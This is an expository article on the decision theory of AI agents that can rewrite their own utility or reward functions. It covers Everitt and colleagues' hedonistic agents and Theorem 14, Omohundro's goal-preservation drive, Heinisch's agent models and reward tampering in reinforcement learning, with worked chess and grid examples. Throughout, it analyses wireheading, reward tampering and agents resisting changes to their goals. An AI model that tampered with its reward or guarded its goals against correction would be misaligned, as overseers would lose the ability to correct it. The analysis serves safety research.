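# Why agents that judge futures by their future utility functions rewrite themselves

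## Agents that can change their own goals

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that chooses actions to do well by some measure. This measure is its utility function, a rule that assigns each course of events a number for how good it is. Designers usually treat this rule as fixed. But an agent that runs on a computer is part of the world it acts on, so its actions may affect its own program, which is called self-modification. For example, a humanoid robot could plug itself into a terminal and patch its code, or a Mars rover could drive into a rock and damage its computer. When an agent changes its utility function, and therefore its goal, the self-modification is called utility rewriting.

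*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that can change its own goal. The agent submits moves such as "Knight F3" through a text interface and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is simply the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to use its intelligence to find good chess moves. However, a bug in the interface makes it also accept the command setAgentUtility("return 1"), which replaces the utility function with a program that returns 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. After that, the agent's utility can fall only if somebody restores the old function.

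Whether the agent has any reason to submit that command depends on how it adds up utility over its future. Stating this precisely requires a few definitions.

### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, aₜ, and the environment returns a percept, eₜ, which is everything the agent receives at that step. For the chess agent, the action is the string it submits, and the percept is the board description plus the reward. A history, h, is the record of actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on.

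A policy, π, is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history, including histories that will never occur. A program that learns from its games, and so plays the hundredth differently from the first, has not modified itself in the sense of changing its policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms follow a single policy throughout, and that this policy prescribes different moves once the history contains more games.

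The utility function, u, takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from a reward signal, the utility of a history is the last reward in it, so the reward function, the installed program that computes the reward, serves as the utility function. More generally, a utility function can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions.

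An agent collects utility at every step, so it needs a way to weigh soon against late. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which utility counts for less with each step into the future. The total is then

u₁st step + γ × u₂nd step + γ² × u₃rd step + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the chess agent compares two plans, each lasting two steps. A cautious plan gives utility 0.5 at both steps, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. A sacrifice gives only 0.2 now but 1 at the next step, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so the agent prefers the sacrifice. A more impatient agent, with γ at 0.5, would prefer the cautious plan, which would total 0.75 against 0.7 for the sacrifice. Utility at each step is at most 1, so the total for an agent that never stops is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

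Real plans have uncertain results. The agent therefore also has a belief, ρ, which gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. If the sacrifice succeeds only eight times in ten and earns nothing at the second step otherwise, its expected total falls to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the cautious plan wins after all. The value function, V, is this expected, discounted total. For an agent that cannot modify itself, the value of following policy π after history h is

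V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ × V(π, hae) ]

Here a is the action that π prescribes after h, e is the percept that follows, hae is the history with both added, and E is the average over percepts, weighted by their probabilities under ρ. The value of a policy is the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of following the policy from there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

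Only one utility function appears in this formula. That is harmless while the agent has only one.

### How the model lets an agent edit its goal

To bring in self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into a pair:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The first part, ǎₜ, is the world action, which affects the environment. The second, uₜ₊₁, is the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that moves its knight and keeps its current utility function chooses the pair (Knight F3, uₜ). An agent that exploits the bug chooses some world action together with the constant utility function, which gives 1 to every history. If only one utility function is available, the agent is equivalent to the ordinary agent of the previous section.

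The pairing in the formal model lets the agent make an edit without giving up a move, whereas the command in the chess story uses up a turn in which the agent could have moved a piece.

An edit to the utility function at one step shapes behaviour at all later steps, because the agent chooses each action by the utility function it holds at the time. Everitt and colleagues also study agents that edit their policy directly, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can. This theoretical program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Goal edits can produce just as wide a range of behaviour. For any policy in the ordinary model, one can write a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and an agent with that function will follow the policy. Unlike a policy edit, a goal edit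 may change the score that the future receives as well as what happens in it.

One of the model's strong assumptions is that the agent can make any edit at any time. Everitt and colleagues grant that this overstates what a real agent could do, but they want to show that a well-designed agent would leave its goal alone even if it could make any edit. An agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong. The assumption is more of a limitation for the opposite result, that a badly designed agent will rewrite its goal, because a system that cannot change its utility function will not rewrite it, even if doing so would score higher under its value function.

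The agent also knows what each edit does, so it does not have to find the bug by chance or guess what the command might install. Everitt and colleagues name this as the first assumption to relax, so that the agent would learn the consequences of self-modification as it learns everything else.

Finally, utilities and beliefs do not depend on the edits themselves. Each utility function must give a history the same value when every edit is removed from it, leaving only world actions and percepts. This rules out a utility function that punishes self-modification, which would be the obvious remedy. Everitt and colleagues prefer to do without one because some edits are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations without changing its behaviour, and a rule that permits only the useful ones may be hard to write. Similarly, the probability of the next percept depends on what the agent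 has done in the world and not on which utility function it has installed, so nobody in the environment can notice an edit and react to it. The model also leaves out anyone else who might change the agent's goal, such as the person in the chess example who puts the old function back.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

According to an influential argument, the chess agent should leave the command alone. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist then building self-improving software at his own company, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

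The argument begins with the rational agent of economics, which Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes. Such an agent keeps its preferences, in a utility function, separate from its beliefs about what leads to what, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. If one of the available actions changes the utility function, the agent's later choices will serve the new function, so they will tend to neglect whatever the old one valued and may work directly against it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. To the book-lover, that future is about as bad as a future can be, so it will refuse the change and guard against it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a milder example, in which a chess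 robot resists an attempt to add checkers to its utility function because it would then play less chess. Omohundro expected such systems to copy their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places.

The strength of the tendency is debatable. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow concluded from decision theory that an agent with randomly chosen desires is only biased towards certain choices, not guaranteed to make them. But the bias does favour preserving the agent's desires, so Gallow's result weakens the claim without reversing it.

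Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which an agent would change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself. For example, if an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function with one that is always zero. A very large utility function might take up so much storage that deleting the parts unlikely to matter is worthwhile. An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a taste for costly revenge to its goals and showing the change to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro later added that a system losing a war might agree to changes that keep some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction.

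In all of these cases, the edit has some effect that makes it worthwhile under the agent's current utility function. Everitt and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that a utility function cannot refer to the agent's edits, that storing one uses no resources, and that no opponent or conqueror can respond to what the agent has installed. So if an agent in their model still has an incentive to rewrite its goal, the incentive must come from how the agent scores the future.

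### Which utility function judges the future?

Omohundro said that "AIs will want to preserve their utility functions" because the way to maximise your utility is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility". This is close to a tautology for an agent with a fixed goal, but if the agent can change its goal, "your utility" could mean utility according to either the function it holds today or the one it will hold when the future in question arrives.

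Suppose the edit replaces the chess robot's goal with winning at checkers. Afterwards the robot wins many games of checkers and never plays chess. This future is worthless by the chess function but excellent by the checkers function. The robot has the same beliefs and foresees the same events whichever function it uses, but it should refuse the edit if it judges by the chess function and has no reason to refuse if it judges by the checkers function. Omohundro assumed that an agent judges by its current function. In the Singularity Summit talk, he said that an agent with an altered utility function will tend to act in ways that are bad "from their current perspective". His argument needs this assumption, which does not follow from the definition of a rational agent. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that the drive to preserve goals works only if the agent foresees what its edits will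 do and judges the future by its current utility function.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends. They reason that the agent has not failed at anything before the change, and that the old goal, though unachieved afterwards, is no longer the agent's goal.

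When Southan posted *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic answered with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. According to the paper, she can rationally ignore the button, because on the second day she will no longer have the goal and so will not be failing at it by leaving the wall unpainted. The critic replied that she is already irrational when she decides not to press the button, since she still wants the wall blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that end. The paper anticipates this objection and argues that a goal is unlike other means. If Marian gave up her brushes, she would be failing at a goal she still has, which is not true if she gives up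 the goal itself. For the critic, this misses the point, because means-rationality depends on whether an agent takes the necessary means, not on whether it ends up having failed.

Another reader thought the paper assumed an agent that scores the future with its later goals. Southan rejected the comparison, saying that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do and claims only that dropping a goal would not be irrational. That claim is much weaker than Omohundro's or its opposite, and it may well be defensible for agents whose goals are loosely specified, as Marian's are. There is less room for dispute about an agent built around a value function, because the formula has to specify a utility function for every future step. Whoever writes it therefore decides which goals the agent uses to judge the future, knowingly or not. If the formula specifies the function that the chess agent holds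 now, and the agent foresees how the edit would change its play, it has no reason to submit "return 1". Everitt and colleagues call the agent "hedonistic" if the formula instead specifies whichever function the agent will hold at each later step. In that case, no plan scores higher than submitting the edit.

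## How a hedonistic value function scores the future

The value function of a hedonistic agent differs from the ordinary one by a single subscript. Everitt and colleagues define it in two lines:

V(π, h) = Q(π, ha), where a is the action that π prescribes after h

Q(π, ha) = E[ uₜ₊₁(hae) + γ × V(π, hae) ]

Q is the value of taking action a now and following π from the next step on. Combining the two lines gives the formula for an agent that cannot modify itself, with uₜ₊₁ in place of u.

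The subscript is t+1 because the action at time t is the pair (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁). The agent installs uₜ₊₁ before the percept eₜ arrives, so by the time there is a result to judge, it already holds the new function, and the new function does the judging. The V on the right repeats the procedure one step later, where uₜ₊₂ scores the result. Written out in full, the value of an action is the expected total of

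uₜ₊₁(history after step t) + γ × uₜ₊₂(history after step t+1) + γ² × uₜ₊₃(history after step t+2) + …

Suppose the chess agent can install a function that scores captured pieces instead of wins. Over the next two steps, some line of play earns 0.5 and 0.5 by the chess function, and 0.8 and 0.7 by the capture function. With γ at 0.9, a hedonistic agent that keeps the chess function values it at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the agent installs the capture function with its first move and keeps it, the value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.43. If it restores the chess function with its second move, the value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25. The play on the board is the same in all three plans, so the chess function would give each plan 0.95.

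The total does not include uₜ, the utility function the agent holds when it chooses, unless the agent keeps that function by setting uₜ₊₁ equal to uₜ. So a hedonistic agent that starts with the goal of winning at chess and one that starts with the goal of winning at checkers give every plan the same value, and therefore share the same best plan, as long as they have the same beliefs, discount factor and utility functions to choose from. The designer's choice of an initial goal can affect that plan only by adding another function that the agent could install. If Omohundro's book-lover were hedonistic, its present love of books would give it no reason to refuse the change.

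Everitt and colleagues chose the word "hedonistic" because such agents want, for each future step, to "then evaluate the situation as having high utility". The agent aims to be satisfied later, by whatever utility function it has at that time, rather than to achieve what it values now. The definition doesn't refer to pleasure or require the agent to feel anything.

### Whose utility function and whose policy

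A value function needs a utility function for each future step and an assumption about which policy will choose the agent's later actions. An edit changes those actions, so an agent that plans to install the checkers function and then keep playing good chess will carry out only the first part of the plan. The hedonistic formula has the same π on both sides, which amounts to assuming that the agent will carry out the whole plan whatever function it has installed. One could instead write πₜ₊₁ on the right, for the policy that the agent will follow after the edit. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem about hedonistic agents also holds for that version.

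Their three types of agent differ on these two choices:

| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy assumed to choose later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold at that step | Either the present one or the one it will have by then |
| "Ignorant" | The one it holds now | The present one |
| Current-utility ("realistic" in the 2016 paper) | The one it holds now | The one it will have by then |

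The ignorant agent plans as if it will never change, while the current-utility agent foresees the change and judges the consequences by its present goal.

A two-step game shows how the choices differ. The agent sends two messages, each either A or B. It knows in advance that a program will replace its payoffs between the two messages.

| Messages | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
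| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent sends A because it expects to send A again and collect 10. But at the second step it has the new payoffs and sends B, which gives the worst result under its original payoffs. A current-utility agent predicts that it will send B at the second step either way. Under its original payoffs, A then B is worth −1 and B then B is worth 1, so it sends B first. A hedonistic agent scores the outcome by the payoffs it will have when the game ends, so it sends A, expecting to send B next, and counts the result as 10.

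The ignorant and hedonistic agents send the same messages. Better foresight would correct the ignorant agent's mistake about its own future behaviour. The hedonistic agent makes no such mistake, so foresight only helps it find plans with higher later payoffs.

### Heinisch's agents

The game comes from the comments on a 2012 LessWrong post by Anja Heinisch, *Universal agents and utility functions*, which anticipated much of the 2016 classification. The post discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which has unlimited computing power and considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen. AIXI maximises a sum of rewards. If the reward comes from a person, Bob, pressing a button, a clever enough AIXI could threaten or deceive Bob into pressing it. Heinisch therefore replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function, U, of everything the agent does and perceives up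 to the end of its planning period. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong reply, writes out the resulting rule. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected U, assuming that all its later actions will maximise the same U.

Heinisch then asked what should happen if the utility function can change. She pictured the agent's goal as text on a screen that may show different goals at different times, and described three ways of building U:

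- Agent 1 optimises for the goal on the screen now and acts as if it will go on doing so.
- Agent 2 anticipates the changes and scores each step by the goal on the screen at that step.
- Agent 3 scores everything in hindsight, by the goal on the screen at the end of the planning period.

A chess robot that will switch to checkers halfway through its planning period could score its future in any of three ways. Agent 1 counts chess wins throughout. Agent 2 counts chess wins before the switch and checkers wins after it. Agent 3 counts only checkers wins, so it has no reason to win at chess even while chess is still its goal. Agent 1 corresponds to the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper, and Agent 2 to the hedonistic one. Agent 3 has no counterpart there.

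To compare the agents, Heinisch used the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment from a 2011 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent is offered maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a "Simpleton" that always takes the same default action. Agent 3 accepts because it scores futures only by its final goal, and the Simpleton's goal gives everything the maximum score. Agent 1 scores accepting and refusing nearly the same because it does not model how the change would affect its later choices.

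Agent 2 uses its current utility function to score the step on which it accepts, so it weighs any loss at that step against the gain at all later ones. Suppose that accepting lowers its utility by 0.6 at that step, and that each later step would be worth 0.6 if it refused and 1 if it accepted. If one later step remains, the gain is 0.4 and Agent 2 refuses. If two remain, the gain is 0.8 and it accepts. Under the 2016 definition, the agent has no such loss to weigh, because the new utility function already scores the step on which the agent installs it.

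Heinisch ruled out Agent 1 because it prepares for opportunities it will predictably not take, and Agent 3 because it will wirehead whenever it can. "This leaves us with Agent model 2", she concluded, inviting readers to point out its flaws. She noted that it resembles people, who sometimes choose bliss over the power to achieve more, and who may pick their goals for the happiness that achieving them will bring. Four years later, Everitt and colleagues judged that the same design had the most problematic failure.

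One reader soon pointed out that Agent 2 escapes wireheading only if it cannot influence its future utility functions. If it can, it will try to end up with ones that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that Agent 2 would probably take the Gambit if enough steps remained. Another reader thought that no formula could help, because any machine that can be built must choose its behaviour by some internal measure, and will change that measure if it can and learns that doing so raises the reading. This assumes that the machine chooses today's action by what the measure will read tomorrow. An agent can instead apply today's measure to tomorrow's events, and then a higher reading tomorrow does not by itself make a future better.

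A third proposal in the comments, "Agent 4", works this way and is essentially the current-utility agent. It judges the future by its current utility function while knowing that it will use a different one to choose its later actions, and it refuses the Gambit. Its proposer described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, that play a game against each other. Heinisch at first took it for Agent 2, understandably, because her first three agents differ only in the U that goes into the same rule, under which every later action maximises the U chosen now. Agent 4 needs a different rule, in which each later action maximises whatever function the agent has by then. After several attempts at the indices, Heinisch wrote down a version that worked and said she liked it, although it was no longer really AIXI.

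### Building a hedonistic agent by accident

Heinisch chose the hedonistic design after comparing it with others, but most designers would arrive at it without making that comparison. Everitt and colleagues argue that anyone who neglects self-modification is likely to build either an ignorant or a hedonistic agent. They connect the hedonistic agent with reinforcement learning, in which the agent optimises the reward it gets at every step.

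The connection is easiest to see in a later paper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function as a program that the agent's actions may alter. Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function installed at that step, so the reward that arrives is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). An agent that plans at time k for the steps up to m could maximise the expected value of either of two sums:

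Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which is R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which is R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the hedonistic pattern. It uses Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each state with the reward function installed when that state occurs. The sum Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead scores every state with the reward function installed at the time of planning. These sums specify only which reward function scores each state. The policy that will produce the states Sₜ is a separate choice, as in the 2016 table.

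The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward per diamond and per rock. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function has the numbers reversed. Visiting the user corrects both numbers, and the agent can also flip either one by stepping on a tile. An optimal standard agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 at every step, whereas the initial reward function and the one the user intended would both give 0 for the same state.

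A designer can get this result without choosing to judge futures by future reward functions. In the pseudo-code that Everitt and colleagues give for a standard agent, a predictive model forecasts the rewards that each policy will bring, and the agent picks the policy with the highest total. The program doesn't contain the reward function. It receives rewards as numbers from outside, so the model predicts the effect of a change to the reward function in the same way as the effect of any other event, such as a diamond reaching the goal area. The better the model forecasts, the more reliably it will predict high rewards for plans that include a favourable change to the reward function.

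To maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), the program must forecast states instead of rewards, then run the present reward function on each forecast. This requires what *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) calls "query access", meaning that the agent can find out what the reward function would return for a situation that has not happened. The usual framework gives the agent only the rewards it receives, so a designer who follows it cannot write this sum.

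Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem either. While the agent cannot alter its reward function, Θₜ equals Θₖ at every step, so the two sums are equal and lead to the same actions. They differ only once the agent can change its reward function, which may be long after the designer has settled on the objective.

The same applies to agents that do not plan with an explicit model. Many of them learn by trial and error how much reward tends to follow each action, and adjust these estimates towards the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. The latest reward is again the output of whichever reward function was running at the time. Everitt and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper with the reward function, whether or not they use a model. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value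 Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a standard learner of this kind in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where rocks normally give a reward of −1 per step and a switch changes this to +10. The learner learned to exploit the switch, although its program contains nothing about reward functions or the possibility of changing them.

This incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. The agent must be able to change its reward function and must discover, by forecasting or by accident, that doing so increases its reward. It also gains nothing from the change if the installed reward function already gives the maximum everywhere. The 2021 paper analyses the objective that a designer sets, and sets aside the possibility that training produces a system that pursues a different one. A system trained on Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) may therefore never act like a hedonistic agent, but its objective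 rewards it for doing so.

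## The proof that a hedonistic agent rewrites itself

Theorem 14 of the 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues concerns a hedonistic agent that can install the constant utility function. Let π′ be the policy that takes the same action at every step, whatever has happened so far. That action pairs some world action, ǎ, with the constant function. According to the theorem, π′ is optimal, so for every policy π and every history h,

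V(π, h) ≤ V(π′, h)

The theorem places no restriction on ǎ. The chess agent could submit "Knight F3" forever, whether or not the move is legal, and no other plan would have a higher value.

The proof compares both sides with the same number, 1/(1 − γ). Under any policy π, each step scores at most 1, whichever utility functions the agent holds along the way, so the discounted total in every possible future is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy's value V(π, h) is an average of these totals, so it is also at most 1/(1 − γ).

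Now suppose that the agent follows π′. When the next percept arrives, the agent already holds the constant function, which gives 1 to the resulting history. This leaves

V(π′, h) = 1 + γ × E[ V(π′, hae) ]

The same equation holds at each later history, so applying it n times gives V(π′, h) = 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ + γⁿ × (a later value), where the later value is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). As n grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the sum of the other terms approaches 1/(1 − γ). V(π′, h) is therefore exactly 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed.

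The argument holds whatever the agent believes, because every possible future has the same total under π′. The agent doesn't need to know anything about chess or what the environment will do next. The argument also holds for any history, so even an agent that has played honestly for a thousand games can do no better than to follow π′ from then on.

### If the agent foresees its later choices

The proof assumes that π′ will go on choosing the agent's actions after the edit. One might expect an agent that foresees a change of policy to hesitate, but the theorem also holds for the version of the value function with πₜ₊₁ on the right:

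Q(π, ha) = E[ uₜ₊₁(hae) + γ × V(πₜ₊₁, hae) ]

The upper limit is 1/(1 − γ), as before, because it depends only on the range of the utility functions. The remaining step is to check that rewriting still reaches it.

With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. After the edit, the agent is still hedonistic and still picks a plan with the highest value. Keeping the constant function is worth 10, so the agent will choose that plan or another worth 10. A total can reach 10 only if every step scores 1, so each later step scores 1 whichever plan the agent chooses, and making the edit now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

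The agent may correctly predict that it will resign every game after the edit. Those resignations would count against the edit if the agent scored them with the chess function, but it scores them with its future constant function, which assigns 1 to a resignation.

### The chess agent's choice

If γ is 0.9 and honest play earns the chess agent an average of 0.6 per step, keeping the chess function is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and installing the constant function is worth 1 × 10 = 10.

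The agent could also play honestly for n steps and then rewrite itself. That plan is worth 6 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 9.6 for a delay of one step and about 7.4 for a delay of ten. The value falls as the delay grows, so the agent does best by rewriting itself immediately.

The discount factor changes the totals but not the decision. With γ at 0.5, honest play is worth 1.2 and rewriting is worth 2. Even an agent that gave almost no weight to anything beyond the next step would rewrite, because the new function already scores that step.

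The decision does depend on γ if the old function scores the step on which the agent rewrites. In the chess story, the command uses up a turn, so suppose that this step earns 0. Rewriting is then worth

0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

and honest play is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). The agent rewrites only if γ is greater than 0.6. With γ at 0.9, it compares 9 with 6 and rewrites. With γ at 0.5, it compares 1 with 1.2 and goes on playing chess.

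More generally, let r be what honest play earns per step and c what the old function gives the step on which the agent rewrites. Rewriting is better if

γ > (r − c)/(1 − c)

When c is 0, the threshold is r. The threshold falls to 0 when c equals r, which can happen if the agent makes a good move and the edit in the same action. Any agent with something to gain will then rewrite itself.

Under this timing, the agent may have a reason to wait. If its next move would win the game and earn a reward of 1, winning first and rewriting itself afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 for rewriting itself at once. The agent postpones the rewrite only when it expects a reward greater than γ from the current step, so a patient agent will wait for a near-certain win but not for an ordinary move.

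Heinisch's Agent 2 accepts a change when its loss at the present step is smaller than its later gain, and the threshold is a special case of this condition. For the chess agent, the loss is r − c and the gain is (1 − r) × γ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the loss is 0.6 and the gain is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. When γ is 0.6, both are 0.6, so the agent is indifferent. Heinisch used a planning period of fixed length instead of a discount factor, so the number of steps left after the change replaces γ/(1 − γ).

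### The Simpleton Gambit

Heinisch was analysing the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring introduced in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) to ask whether various agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Their agents resemble AIXI but can change their own code. The environment can read that code but not alter it, which makes a bargain possible because the environment can respond to the changes an agent makes to itself.

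In the chess story, a sponsor might promise the agent a reward of 1 at every step if it turns itself into a program that always submits the same string. If the agent believes the sponsor, it should accept even if it judges the future by its current utility function, because that function counts rewards and the offer brings more of them.

The Gambit can also tempt agents that are not hedonistic. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy surveys Orseau and Ring's results and reports that agents built to reach a fixed goal or to gain knowledge will modify their code under pressure from the environment, while an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code will not.

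In the 2016 model, percepts cannot depend on the agent's edits to itself, so the environment cannot reward the agent for making one. The hedonistic agent in Theorem 14 gains because a different utility function will score the same events. Heinisch's version of the Gambit keeps the bargain, but as in Theorem 14, the gain comes from the new utility function, in this case the Simpleton's own, which supplies the maximal utility.

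### When the old goal is already satisfied

Theorem 14 proves that rewriting is optimal, but its inequality allows ties, so some other policy may be just as good. An agent that keeps its old utility function ties with π′ only if it is certain to get utility 1 at every step, since any chance of a lower utility brings its expected value below 1/(1 − γ).

The chess agent cannot be certain of this, because in the 2016 model an agent assigns every possible percept a probability above zero. It therefore always expects some chance of a reward below 1. Honest play is then worth less than 10 however well the agent plays, so the agent has a strict incentive to rewrite itself.

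An agent may gain nothing by rewriting itself if its goal depends only on its own actions. Suppose its utility is 1 whenever its latest action is "Knight F3". It can submit that string at every step and reach the maximum value without editing itself. Installing the constant function would give it the same value, so its value function doesn't determine whether it rewrites itself.

Everitt and colleagues mention an exception in their 2021 paper, which is when the old function gives the maximum in every state. The agent also has nothing to gain from rewriting itself if it can be sure of staying in states that get the maximum, even if other states get less.

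The agent gains (1 − r)/(1 − γ) by rewriting itself. If the chess agent improves until it earns 0.99 per step, this gain falls from 4 to 0.1. A perfect maximiser will still rewrite itself, but a real system that overlooks small differences might not, so success at the intended task could make rewriting less likely in practice.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that agents will choose not to modify their utility functions under certain assumptions, including a tie-breaking rule that an agent makes a change only if it strictly gains by it. Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that some optimal policy leaves the goal alone, when safety requires that every optimal policy do so. But their own Theorem 14 likewise shows only that some optimal policy rewrites the goal. To conclude that every optimal policy does, one must also assume that the old goal cannot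 be fully satisfied. Hibbard's rule would make a hedonistic agent keep a goal that it can fully satisfy, but it would not stop the chess agent from rewriting its goal, because that agent gains 4 by doing so.

### If the constant function is unavailable

A designer who learns of the bug might patch the interface to reject "return 1". The proof then no longer applies as it stands, because π′ is not among the agent's options. The agent will still rewrite itself if any function it can install, together with some way of acting, yields more than honest play. For example, a function that gave 0.9 to every history would be worth 9, so the agent would prefer installing it to playing chess honestly.

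The agent can also switch repeatedly between replacements. Suppose only two other functions are available, one that gives 1 at odd-numbered steps and 0 at even-numbered steps, and one that does the reverse. If the agent adopts one at an odd-numbered step and keeps it permanently, the first is worth about 5.3 and the second about 4.7, both less than the 6 for honest chess. But a hedonistic agent can install whichever function will give 1 at the next step, then switch again for the step after, and this plan is worth 10. A designer who checked each function separately would wrongly conclude that the agent had no reason to adopt either.

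Many functions that are far from constant do as well as the constant one. For example, a function that gives 1 only when the latest action is "Knight F3" gives 0 to almost every history, yet an agent that installs it and submits "Knight F3" at every step gets the full 10. There is a function like this for every policy, so blocking only constant functions would still leave the agent many that do as well.

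Events outside the agent's control can serve almost as well. Suppose the interface returns a description of the board 999 times in 1,000, whatever the agent submits. A function that gives 1 when a description arrives and 0 otherwise is worth 9.99. Yampolskiy's list of ways machines might subvert their own reward includes changing the reward function to favour simple actions or states of the universe "which would occur anyways".

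Yampolskiy also describes Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could change its own heuristics and goals in search of interesting discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inactive the next morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive new discoveries, then met this goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. The new goal was not constant, since an error would have violated it, but inactivity satisfied it completely. Lenat had not given Eurisko a hedonistic value function, so the case illustrates the kind of goal a hedonistic agent could adopt but does not test the theorem.

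### If utilities have no upper bound

The proof uses the upper bound on utility to show that nothing beats the constant function. Without that bound, the chess agent could submit "return 1000" or any larger number. The function that always gives 1,000 is worth 10,000, and the one that always gives a million is worth 10 million. Every such rewrite is worse than another with a larger number, so no policy is optimal and Theorem 14 fails as stated. The agent still has an incentive to rewrite itself, because every plan that keeps the chess function is worse than some rewrite.

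An actual machine would have to store the number somewhere. In one of Yampolskiy's scenarios, a machine tries to convert all the matter in the universe into memory so that it can record an ever larger total. In another, a program keeps raising the points it gets for an action, from one to ten, a hundred and then a million, until it spends all its time on such changes and does no useful work.

An agent with an unbounded utility function may also be unable to compare honest play with rewriting. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. If its utility function is unbounded, then under a few further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may be implausible, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Heinisch points out that expected utility stays finite if the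 agent has finitely many possible percepts and a finite planning period. Each available function then gives every plan a definite value, but there is still no best function to install if the functions' values have no common limit.

The theorem can also hold when the limit on utility per step isn't 1 or changes over time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) note in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that utility per step may grow as long as discounting outpaces the growth. If the maximum starts at 1 and rises by 5% per step while γ is 0.9, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.945), or about 18. A hedonistic agent reaches this total by installing a utility function that gives the current maximum at every step. If the maximum rises by 20% per step, the total can grow without limit.

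### Cost, risk and ignorance

Suppose that the command corrupts the chess program so badly that the agent can never play again. This would not deter the agent, because the constant function assigns 1 to every history, including one in which the agent has wrecked the game. A harmful consequence deters a hedonistic agent only if it occurs at a step that another function will score.

Rewriting is worth less if the agent must prepare for it. If the agent must take n steps to get access to the command, during which the chess function gives it 0, then rewriting is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This is about 6.6 for four steps and 5.9 for five, so the agent will prepare for up to four steps. With γ at 0.99, honest play is worth 60 and immediate rewriting is worth 100, so the agent will prepare for up to fifty steps.

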